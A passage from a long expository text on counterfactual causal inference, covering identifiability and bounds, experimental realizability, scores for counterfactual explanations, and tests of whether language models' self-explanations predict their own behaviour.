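Maringgele and Etesami work out which experiments are worth their cost for narrowing such ranges. In one of their examples, records alone place the share helped between 0 and 0.6. Measuring the success rate under one of the two conditions guarantees a range no wider than 0.5, and measuring both lowers that limit only to 0.4. They also let the analyst choose assumptions, such as monotonicity, from the same list as experiments. This is reasonable for the calculation because both narrow the range, but a false assumption narrows it to the wrong values. A bank that assumed monotonicity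 after the trial would have reported 0.3 when the true share was at least 0.5.

### Counterfactuals that experiments can determine

Some counterfactual questions have a single answer given enough experiments. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, developed a procedure that identifies these questions. One example is the effect of a two-valued treatment on people who did not take it, such as how many applicants outside the trial who decided against the course would have been approved had they taken it.

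Suppose the 90% outside the trial who got approved consist of 60% who took the course and 30% who didn't, and that 65% took it in all. The trial shows that 70% would succeed if everyone took it. Of these 70 percentage points, 60 come from people who take the course anyway. The other 10 must come from the 35% who don't, so

P(yₓ | x′) = (P(yₓ) − P(x, y)) / P(x′) = (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.35 ≈ 0.29.

About 29% of those who stayed away would have succeeded with the course. Without it, 86% of them (30 of 35) succeeded, so on the whole they chose well. Nobody observed any of these people taking the course, but the 29% figure is the only value consistent with both the trial and the records.

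Shpitser and Pearl write the share of people a treatment helps as P(yₓ, y′ₓ′), the probability that the same person would succeed with the treatment and fail without it. If the treatment directly affects the outcome, even the results of all possible experiments cannot determine this counterfactual probability without an added assumption such as monotonicity.

The procedure starts from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and a mark between any two variables that share hidden causes.

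1. Draw a copy of the diagram for every world that the question mentions, and let all copies share the same background factors.
2. Merge variables that must have the same value in different worlds. An applicant's age, for instance, is the same with and without the course.
3. Divide the result into clusters of variables linked by shared background factors.
4. If a cluster needs the same cause to have two different values at once, report failure. Otherwise, return a formula that uses only experimental results.

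The procedure fails at the last step for the share of applicants helped by the course, because an applicant's two outcomes depend on the same background factors but require conflicting conditions, taking the course and not taking it. Shpitser and Pearl also prove that the procedure is complete. Whenever it fails, there are two causal models with the same diagram and experimental results but different counterfactual answers, so no other method could find the answer from the same information.

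Subtraction can show how untreated people would have fared with treatment because there are only two options. With three, the equation has two unknowns, one for each group that chose a different option. Xia and colleagues describe a casino with three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2, that each pay out 40% of the time. In the simple version, every customer has a 40% chance of winning on every machine. In the other version, the casino uses a customer's mood to predict which machine they will choose, then sets that machine's chance to 40% and the other two to 60% and 20%. Customers who chose machine 2 would then have won 60% of the time on machine 0. Both versions produce the same records of play and the same results when customers are assigned to machines at random.

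A causal diagram rules out the second version if it shows no hidden cause of both the choice of machine and the chance of winning. Xia and colleagues developed a method for training neural networks consistent with a given diagram, and they prove that it correctly decides whether the diagram and the data determine a counterfactual. But somebody has to supply the diagram, and if the casino does read its customers' moods, a diagram that leaves this out gives a definite but wrong answer.

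Under stronger assumptions about the equations, experiments determine more counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl note that in linear models they determine all of them. Joe's exam score was such a case, because his equations add the background factor to everything else. Once an experiment has measured the weights, we can use Joe's own data to calculate what he would have scored with twice the homework.

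*Counterfactual World Models* applies the same idea to physical systems. The method estimates where the boat would have gone on another heading by adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings to the place where the boat actually ended up. This is exact if the effects of steering and current add up, and nearly exact over short times if they act as separate forces. In four simulated systems, where the true counterfactual is known, the method explained 86–96% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 38–46% for the uncorrected predictions. It is unreliable for a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command, because the size of the hidden disturbance then depends on the action.

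### Sampling a counterfactual in an experiment

The calculations above combine measurements of different people. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask when a researcher can instead sample a counterfactual quantity by measuring all its parts on the same person, and they call such a quantity *realizable*. Researchers had generally believed that experiments could sample only from the first two levels.

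Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl had already identified one exception in 2015. In the casino, their method is to ask each customer which machine they want to play, then send them to a random one. The success rate on machine 0 among customers who wanted machine 2 can then be measured as an ordinary average, 40% in one version of the casino and 60% in the other. This works only if people reveal their natural choice before the assignment overrides it and asking doesn't change that choice.

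Raghavan and Bareinboim generalize this by separately randomizing the value that each mechanism receives. In their first example, a government suspects that a program that issues speeding tickets from video treats some car colors unfairly. Color could also affect ticketing indirectly if other drivers react to a red car and change its speed. Randomly assigning car colors to people would mix the two effects, so the auditors leave the car and the traffic alone and recolor the car in the video. The program then receives video of a red car moving at the blue car's speed, which combines the color from one world with the speed from another. The auditors can sample this combination because color reaches the program only through the pixels.

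The second example is a college with two programs, one for admission and one for financial aid. The college wants to know whether an applicant of one race who was admitted without aid would have received aid if the aid program had thought they were of another race. Changing the name on the whole application can't show this, but the college can find out by putting one name on the copy for the admission program and another on the copy for the aid program. In 1,000 simulated training runs, classifiers trained with penalties based on ordinary interventions had a gap of more than 5 percentage points about half the time. Classifiers trained with the directly measured counterfactual nearly always had a gap below 5 points. But the applicants were simulated, and the design assumes that only the name reveals an applicant's race.

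The method fails when one person would have to go through the same mechanism twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume this is impossible, since a drug may leave a patient changed even if an antidote reverses its effects. They then prove an exact criterion, which involves tracing each outcome in the question back through everything that contributes to it. An experimenter who can randomize every input separately can sample the combination of outcomes unless the same variable appears under two different conditions, in which case no experiment can. For instance, if one clerk reads each application and writes a summary for both of the college's programs, the design fails because the clerk would have to read the same application under both names.

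Holland's fundamental problem follows as a special case. The bank's statement to a refused applicant can't be tested either, because it combines the actual refusal without the course and the supposed result with it, and the same mechanism produces both. Knowing what the applicant would have chosen doesn't change this.

The assumption that each case can be observed only once doesn't hold for a deterministic program, so the college can run the aid program on the same application under both names and record both answers.

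### Models that predict from named features

Some models are built so that people can ask counterfactual questions about them. A *concept-based model* first describes an image with named features, such as whether the person is smiling, and then predicts from those features alone. In *From Black-box to Causal-box* (technical report R-127, Columbia University's Causal AI Lab), Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim examine when such a model has a definite answer to a question like "would it still have rated this face attractive had the person not smiled?" They count an answer as definite if all models of the same design that fit the observed images, features and predictions give that answer.

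In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model rates a face attractive if the person smiles or has high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheekbones, which look high in 60% of smiling people and 30% of the others. If a smiling man with high cheekbones had not smiled, the model would still have rated him attractive only if his cheekbones still looked high. Hwang and colleagues give two sets of equations that fit these percentages. In the first, unrelated factors determine whether cheekbones look high with and without a smile, and the probability that his would still look high is 0.3. (The paper prints 0.2, but its equations give 0.3.) In the second, a common factor affects both situations, and the probability is 0.5. As in the trial, the data fix the rates with and without a smile but don't show how the two outcomes are related in one person.

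Mathematical proofs show that a counterfactual question about a model has a determined answer exactly when each feature the model uses is either changed by the question or unaffected by those changes. If a bank's model uses income and savings, for example, a question that begins "had your income been higher" has no determined answer, because savings depend on income. The answer becomes determined if the model leaves out savings, or if the question specifies both values, as in "had your income been 50,000 and your savings 15,000". A nearest-input search in effect answers this second kind of question.

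When the condition holds, one can simply extract the features, overwrite the ones in question, and rerun the last part of the model. This requires a list of the features that the change would affect, but not the full causal diagram. For any set of questions, there is a single largest set of features that keeps all the answers determined. Leaving out the rest can make predictions less accurate, and a model that has to answer more questions can use fewer features. A model can have a determined answer about a raise because it doesn't use savings, but that answer doesn't show how a person's savings would respond to the raise.

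Hwang and colleagues also prove that such questions never have a determined answer for a model that predicts directly from pixels. Suppose that the people in a set of photographs smile exactly when they are at a party. One network looks for smiles and another looks for party decorations. They agree on every photograph, but they would disagree about a party guest who had not smiled. The proof covers what one can infer from observed images and predictions. It does not rule out experiments on the model, such as editing the smile out of a photograph and running both networks, which would reveal the difference. Making that edit raises a harder question about the input counterfactual, which is what else in the photograph would have been different if the person had not smiled.

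They tested the theory on artificial images of colored digits with known causal rules, where the most accurate model had a large error for changes to the digit, as predicted. In a second test, on photographs of celebrities, a model that used only smiling and gender gave higher attractiveness ratings when they switched the smile on. They describe this result as matching common sense, but it is weak support because no pair of photographs shows the same moment with and without the smile.

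### Dawid's objection

According to Shpitser and Pearl's summary, the statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) that researchers should avoid counterfactuals in causal analysis because nobody can test them directly, and using them could lead to metaphysical or mistaken conclusions that the data don't support. Raghavan and Bareinboim quote Dawid as saying that nobody can check the modeling assumptions about counterfactuals either. A bank that took this advice could publish the 70% and 40% success rates it observed, but would not say how many applicants the course helped.

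The two worlds show why this objection is serious. If a bank had announced after the trial that "the course helped 30% of participants", its claim would have depended on the assumption that the course harmed nobody.

Bareinboim and colleagues mention Dawid's skepticism but hold that if a system has causal mechanisms, its counterfactuals are well defined even when nobody knows those mechanisms. This answers the charge that counterfactual statements are meaningless, but it doesn't help anyone check them.

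Shpitser and Pearl reply, convincingly, that we need counterfactual analysis to find out which counterfactuals are testable. Someone who refused to write down P(yₓ | x′) would never discover that a trial and some records determine it. They also argue that no counterfactual is metaphysical if one can justify an assumption such as linearity. But experiments can't always justify that assumption. In the example with U and 1 − U, only the first world is linear in the sense that matters, and no experiment can tell it from the second. The justification has to come from other knowledge, such as that a current and a propeller push on a boat separately. Few assumptions about people's finances are as secure as that one.

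Raghavan and Bareinboim respond that experiments can sample some counterfactuals, so not all of them are unobservable. Their casino-style designs and recolored videos support this. But their own theorem confirms that one person's outcomes under two treatments cannot both be observed. This is the case that troubled Dawid most, and an explanation of an individual refusal depends on it.

The bank cannot observe the share of applicants the course helps, but Tian and Pearl's bounds put it between 50% and 60%, given the trial results and the 90% success rate among people who chose for themselves. In the trial, 60% of those without the course were refused, so at least 50/60, or 83%, of these people would have been approved had they taken it. This result does not require assuming linearity or monotonicity.

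## Scores that judge an explanation by distance, sparsity and plausibility

Most researchers who build programs for counterfactual explanations score the changed records that their programs produce, rather than calculating bounds like Tian and Pearl's. Moraffah and colleagues recommended this scoring because the ground truth is missing, and listed properties that a good explanation should have.

Most of the properties the survey lists also appear in Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, a paper about generating counterfactual explanations quickly. That paper uses them to describe a useful and interpretable counterfactual, while the survey puts them under causal evaluation. They can be evidence of causal correctness only if causally correct explanations tend to score better on them than incorrect ones.

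### What each score measures

- *Validity* is the share of changed records for which the model gives the desired output.
- *Proximity* is the closeness of the changed record to the original one.
- *Sparsity* is the number of entries changed, and fewer is better.
- *Diversity* is the average distance between the explanations in a set offered to the same person. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a diverse set lets applicants choose the change that is easiest for them.
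- *Plausibility* is closeness to the training data, for example the average distance from the changed record to the five most similar training records.

Validity is the only one of these scores that requires running the model on the changed record. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that all its scores except validity and sparsity depend on a distance function. As the loan example showed, the choice of distance function can determine whether an applicant's explanation cites income or savings. The nearest-input search also minimizes distance, so a good proximity score mainly shows that the search worked.

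Van Looveren and Klaise proposed a more elaborate plausibility score, IM1. It uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress a record and rebuild it, and which work best on records like those they were trained on. If x′ is the changed record, then

IM1 = ‖x′ − AEₜ(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AEₒ(x′)‖² + ε),

where AEₜ learned from records in the desired class (say, approved applicants), AEₒ learned from the original class (refused applicants), and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low value means that x′ looks more like an approved applicant than a refused one. Their example is a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms on paper may push the valuation above that figure, but the floor area would still be typical of a cheaper house, so they do not consider this explanation very interpretable.

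### Two explanations with equal scores

Suppose a bank records only income and savings, both in standard deviations above the average, and its model approves a loan if income + savings ≥ 1. The model refuses an applicant who is average on both. Here are two candidate explanations:

- A: "had your savings been 1, the loan would have been approved" (income 0, savings 1)
- B: "had your income been 1, the loan would have been approved" (income 1, savings 0)

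Suppose we also know that savings do not affect income, but income affects savings according to savings = 0.6 × income + U, where U is 0 for this applicant. Explanation A respects this dependency, because a gift could raise savings to 1 and leave income at 0. Explanation B does not, because with an income of 1 this applicant would have had savings of 0.6.

Both records flip the decision, and both change one entry by one standard deviation, so they tie on validity, sparsity and proximity. If income and savings each follow a bell curve, the equation also makes the training data symmetric, so applicants with an income of 0 and savings of 1 are exactly as common as applicants with an income of 1 and savings of 0. The two records therefore tie on plausibility and, apart from chance differences in training the autoencoders, on IM1. Diversity is measured for the pair, so it can't rank one record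 above the other.

More data would not break the tie. If savings affected income instead, according to income = 0.6 × savings + U, the data would look the same and both records would keep their scores, but B would be the explanation consistent with the dependency.

Sparsity can even favor the wrong record. The lowest income that would actually have been enough is 0.625, which would also produce savings of 0.375. A record with both changes gets a worse sparsity score than B, which leaves out the extra savings.

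A similar problem arises with real features. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) discuss an explanation in which someone gets a master's degree without getting any older. Nobody can do this, but many people of the same age may have a master's degree, so the changed record looks plausible. They conclude that feasibility is causal and that statistical constraints alone can't capture it.

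They propose a different distance. For an entry with known causes, it measures how far the new value is from the value that the causal equation predicts from the causes' new values. For explanation A, the distance is 0 for income plus |1 − 0| for savings, which is 1. For B, it is 1 for income plus |0 − 0.6| for savings, which is 1.6. This distance separates the two only because it uses the equation, and it would rank them the other way round if savings affected income. It also compares savings with the average for a given income and ignores the applicant's own background factor, so it would penalize an unusually thrifty applicant's record for keeping the same savings.

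### Benchmarks and disagreements between scores

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) used these scores to compare 11 methods on three datasets with two kinds of model, and no method was best on everything. On a credit dataset with a neural network, one method made no unnecessary changes but flipped only 7% of decisions. Wachter and colleagues' search flipped all of them, but its records contained an average of about 6.6 changes that could have been undone one at a time without losing the approval. The search therefore often failed to find the nearest record, and the argument that a changed race entry proves the model uses race depends on finding it. *CARLA* left out methods that use a causal model, because they usually need the true causal graph.

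*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same training data and models for each method. Again, no method led on all scores. Among methods that explain individual decisions, CADEX produced the closest records, DiCE changed the fewest entries, and PPCEF and CCHVAE produced records more typical of the training data. The scores have different winners because they measure different things, so a method's overall rank depends on how much weight each score gets. The benchmark doesn't show which weights would favor causally correct explanations.

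Scores meant to measure the same thing can disagree too. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) used both IM1 and IM2. IM2 is low when an autoencoder trained on the desired class and one trained on all classes rebuild a record in similar ways. Some changed inputs from an older method looked less realistic than those from the new method and had a worse IM2, yet their IM1 was much better. Across the whole test, each method had the better IM1 in half of the comparisons, but the new method had the better IM2 in 62% of them.

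Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested such scores on images. They found that tiny, unrealistic changes, like those in adversarial attacks, often got good scores. IM1 may also be low simply because images of the desired class are easier to rebuild. They propose checking whether a second classifier, which they call an oracle, puts the changed image in the same class as the first classifier does, which helps to filter out changes that only work on one model. But even if the two classifiers disagree, the change still altered the first model's output, so the prediction counterfactual is true of that model even though it may score poorly for realism.

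### Agreement with rules and causal constraints

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) tested explanations against rules that hold throughout a dataset. A program had found most of the rules. One rule about New York homes is that a home with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type is never smaller. They used DiCE to explain predictions for 10 records from each of four datasets, and repeated this 10 times. Between 55.9% and 100% of the changed records DiCE produced broke at least one rule, depending on the dataset.

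They also tried four methods designed to keep changed records close to the training data. On census data, every usable record from these methods broke at least one rule, with an average of between 3.5 and 4.1 broken rules per record. The test was small, with at most 10 records per method.

Asael and colleagues then built a method that never breaks the rules. On two of the datasets where all of DiCE's records had broken rules, the new method's distance score was less than 10% worse than DiCE's, and its diversity score was less than 2% worse. A reader could hardly have told from those two scores alone which method's records broke the rules.

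Some of the violations may be harmless, though. In one of their examples, the rule about home sizes excludes a one-bedroom Manhattan condo of 1,750 square feet because the data include a two-bedroom condo of 1,400 square feet, even though such a large one-bedroom condo could exist. The rules also describe patterns in data without any causal direction, so they would not distinguish explanation A from explanation B either.

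Testing against rules is circular when a program already enforces the rules that the score checks. *PACE* (2026) reports perfect plausibility for its own method and acknowledges that the method's design guaranteed this. The other methods in the test also got perfect scores once they had to choose from the same rule-abiding records. *PACE* therefore adds an independent check, the average distance from a record to its five nearest training records, which was 0.354 for its own method and 0.944 for an unconstrained search. This supports the claim that the method's records are typical, but it is still a measure of plausibility.

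*RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2025) offers a more direct comparison with causal constraints and repeats the claim that counterfactual explanations belong on the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. One of its datasets is artificial, with seven features generated by known equations. The paper scores nine methods on plausibility, defined as the share of changed records inside the valid region of the data. It also uses a causal edge score, which measures how likely the changed records are under the true causal equations compared with the originals. Values near zero are best.

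All nine methods scored a perfect 1.000 for plausibility, but their causal edge scores ranged from −4.7 to −27.7. That range exaggerates the spread, because both extremes came from methods that usually failed to flip the decision. Among the six methods that flipped it at least 80% of the time, causal edge scores ranged from −6.6 to −12.3. Two of these six have almost identical results on every score, which may be a copying error, but neither is at an end of the range. Building causal knowledge into a method did not guarantee a good result, since CEILS uses causal relationships and scored worst of the six.

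The equations for this dataset also make the sixth and seventh features add up to exactly 100. Arefeen and colleagues say their method may not preserve such a constraint, yet it gets a perfect plausibility score.

### Agreement with people

By 2021, researchers had published at least 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations. Of 117 papers on the subject, only 25 (21%) tested a particular method with users, and only 7 compared methods with each other this way. Some of the few results did not match the standard scores. In studies at the University of Ulm, for example, people preferred explanations with two or three changed entries to those with one, although a single change gets the best sparsity score.

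*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scores with the judgments of 167 people. The participants rated 85 explanations of predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation got about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score.

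Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this average, and the correlation was a modest 0.31. The trust score compares a changed record's distance from its new class with its distance from other classes. The other six scores all had correlations weaker than 0.1. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in explanations for the mushroom dataset but more comprehensive explanations for the obesity dataset. They found no significant correlations for the heart disease dataset.

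They then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven scores. Most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. In the example they report in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained about a third of the variation in the ratings, and using more than three or four scores made the predictions worse.

The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations within each dataset. All the explanations came from one method, Van Looveren and Klaise's, so the scores may have varied less than they would across several methods. The results are good evidence against using these scores instead of asking people, but they don't rule out weaker correlations.

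Human ratings do not supply the missing ground truth either. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses data in which 206 people rated 30 explanations on eight qualities, including trust, completeness and feasibility. The raters could say whether a change seemed feasible, but they could not know what else would have changed in the life of the person the explanation was about.

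### Reasons to keep the scores

The scores take little computation because they need only the model, the training data and the changed records. They also make programs comparable if everyone defines them in the same way, but definitions sometimes differ. Moraffah and colleagues define diversity as the distance between several explanations, whereas Liedeker and colleagues define it as how unrelated the changed entries are within a single explanation. Benchmarks such as CEL help by applying one set of definitions to every program.

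The scores also measure things that matter to applicants. An explanation that lists two changes is easier to follow than one that lists twelve, and no applicant can act on advice to become three years younger. Low validity is a serious fault because the bank would be promising approvals that its model would not give. In CEL, the AReS method, which looks for rules that apply to everyone, flipped only 17% of decisions on census data.

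A bank could reasonably use these scores to discard bad explanations before showing any to applicants. Explanations A and B would both pass. To choose between them, the bank would have to know whether income affects savings or savings affect income.

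## Rerunning the model on a changed input

A bank can check a prediction counterfactual directly by rerunning its model on the changed record, so it does not need a proxy score. The same check works for language models, using a changed text instead of a record, but it is harder when the model picks its output partly at random.

### Both answers from one respondent

When Holland's unit is a model, a researcher can observe both potential outcomes. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, make this point about simulated survey respondents. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, answer the Bank of England's Inflation Attitudes Survey in the role of people who had really taken part. Each prompt described a person's age, income, region, housing and so on. One version of the prompt also listed recent price rises, such as 17% for food and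 88% for energy, and another version left them out. If xᵢ describes respondent i and g is the model's answer, the effect of the price information on this respondent is

τᵢ = g(with prices; xᵢ) − g(without prices; xᵢ).

This difference has the same form as Holland's Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u), but here the researchers observe both terms. With the model's randomness turned off, the simulated respondents' average estimate of current inflation was 10.8% with the price information and 3.2% without it.

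The assumptions behind Holland's light switch still have to hold, but with a model the researcher can enforce them. Temporal stability requires a frozen model. Anesti and colleagues found that answers given without price information rose by about 3 percentage points per year of release date across OpenAI's models. Running one prompt on an older version and the other on a newer one would therefore have led a researcher to mistake part of this drift for an effect of the prices. Causal transience requires that the first run not affect the second, so the second prompt has to go into a new conversation. The rest of the prompt also has to match, including the order of the answer options. The researchers shuffled the options for each respondent because language models are sensitive to their order, so a comparison isolates the effect of the changed input only if the respondent gets the same order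 both times.

Anesti and colleagues also wanted to divide the effect among food, energy and other prices. They ran the model with different combinations of actual and long-run average price rises, because the effect of energy prices may depend on food prices. To get a single number for energy, they averaged four comparisons with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The result is a Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. Rerunning the model provides all four comparisons, but the weights are a convention. Just one of the four comparisons addresses what this respondent would have answered if only the energy figure had been average.

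These answers come from the model rather than from British households. The simulated answers hardly correlated with those of the real people in the prompts (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Rerunning the model doesn't reveal the outcome counterfactual, which is what one of these people would have told the Bank of England without having seen any food prices.

### Explanations that a model writes about itself

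Language models can write their own counterfactual explanations, such as "if the patient's blood pressure had been 110, I would have predicted a low risk". Such an explanation is a claim about the model, so one can test it by changing the blood pressure to 110 in the patient's description and running the model again.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reran seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on changed inputs. They chose tasks small enough to get each model's answer for every possible input in advance. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible people, and the researchers ran each model on all of them. They therefore knew which changed record was the nearest one that flipped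 the prediction, without relying on a search that might miss it.

They then asked the model for a counterfactual explanation and entered the changed record in a new conversation. When they asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, 97% of the explanations in the income task did so, averaged over the models. But the changes were usually much larger than necessary. To get a house valued at more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, 46% of the time. Such an explanation is true but nearly useless, since it only shows that the model predicts a high value for an enormous house.

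When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, only 36% of the explanations in the income task flipped it. Most of the others changed the input too little. Across all models and tasks, 15% of explanations named a nearest record, compared with 3% without this instruction.

Mayne and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the failures. Unstable predictions were not the main one, because 91% of the failed explanations from Llama 3.3 70B in the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Difficulty measuring distance was not the main reason either, at least for the best models, since o3 picked the nearest of four records every time. The researchers also read 30 samples of the reasoning that one DeepSeek model wrote before answering. The reasoning was about an outside classifier, with no mention of how the model itself would classify the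 changed record. Prompting the model to consider this raised the share of successful explanations only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on texts in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten openly available models with 1 to 72 billion parameters classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then edited the text to get the opposite answer and classified the edited version. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model flipped its own classification 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Overall, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw no such link with general ability, perhaps because replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" is easier than finding the exact age at which a prediction changes.

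Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how many of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its classification and then changed only those. This usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the words people had marked. The researchers conclude that it also made the explanations less faithful, but their results support a weaker claim, that the flip rate fell for some of the larger models. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, for example, it fell from 94% to 83%. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 63% of these edits flipped the classification, compared with 62% for a plain instruction. The edits therefore matched human judgments considerably better without predicting the model's behavior much better, which is a good reason to run the model instead of relying on overlap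 with those judgments.

In an example from the study, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and the model's prediction flips. The rerun shows that these changes together are enough to flip the prediction. To find out whether each was necessary, one would have to undo them one at a time, as with the suburb in Baron's example. The rerun also doesn't show whether a reviewer who had liked the film would have written the edited text.

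### Predicting a model's other answers

Many explanations do not name a changed input but still lead readers to expect certain answers to other inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to other inputs.

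Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ only in age. For each pair, five other language models saw the first case and the tested model's answer to it, and predicted its answer to the second case. They did this once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

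gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If 70% of predictions are right without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. The tested models had gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was 43% for predictions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men.

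Some apparent failures may be due to chance, since the researchers recorded only one answer per case from each tested model. They estimated the effect of chance by running two of the models many times. Someone who knew the most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 36% and 35%, so chance explains less than half of the shortfall.

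But a good score doesn't prove that an explanation identifies the right cause. The second case could differ from the first in two features, such as education and occupation. If the model's answer changes because of occupation, an explanation that mentions only education can still lead to a correct prediction. Running the model on records that change one feature at a time would show which feature changed the answer.

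Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. They take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a different test, which trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. After training on the same data about one model, the other model predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. The two papers disagree about where a correct explanation comes from, but anyone with access to the model can check whether a prediction is correct by running the changed prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues point out.

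### Answers that vary from run to run

Karvonen and colleagues also built a system that finds odd behavior in language models and investigates it by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a computer script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

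*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a single run is not definitive. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measured how often a behavior occurred across repeated runs. They counted an edit as changing the behavior only if this rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They also filtered out behavior that shifts for no apparent reason, such as when a trivial change in wording changes a story's protagonist from Sarah to Anna.

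But 26 out of 30 and 1 out of 30 are rates under two conditions, like the approval rates with and without the budgeting course, so they belong to the second level of the causal hierarchy. They do not directly show whether a particular wrong response would have been right if the parameters had been called "a" and "b". That hardly matters here, because if the rates are exact, bounds like those from the trial imply that at least 96% of the wrong responses would have been right. When an edit changes the rate only a little, the bounds are much wider.

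Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero can avoid the problem, because the model then always picks its highest-scoring option. However, if the deployed model runs at a higher temperature, this tests a different system from the one people use. In the inflation survey, the price information raised the average answer by 7.6 percentage points at temperature zero and by 6.7 at a temperature of 1.5.

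### Scores plus noise

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score s(w) for every token w in its vocabulary, and the probability of choosing w is

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sampling software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The formula fixes how often each token appears in the long run. It doesn't fix how the software makes the draw, so it leaves the structural causal model incomplete.

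Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, complete it with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. Every token gets its own random noise U(w), and the next token is the one with the largest total:

next token = the w for which s(w) + U(w) is largest.

If the noise values are independent and come from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below u is exp(−exp(−u)), each token wins with exactly the probability p(w). Everything random is now in the noise, which plays the part of the background factors. Given a text that the model has already written, one can then go through Pearl's three steps:

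1. Infer the noise. For each position in the text, draw the total of the token that appeared from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(s(v)). Then draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, but only from values below the winner's total. Subtract each token's score from its total to get its noise.
2. Make the change, for example to the prompt or to the model itself.
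3. Generate the text again. At each position, compute the new scores, add the noise from step 1 and pick the largest total. If the new text gets longer than the original, draw fresh noise for the remaining positions.

The first step randomly draws one of the many noise values that would have produced the original text, so it does not recover the actual noise. Repeating the procedure can therefore give a different counterfactual text. If step 2 changes nothing, step 3 always reproduces the original text exactly, whereas two ordinary runs would usually differ even without any change.

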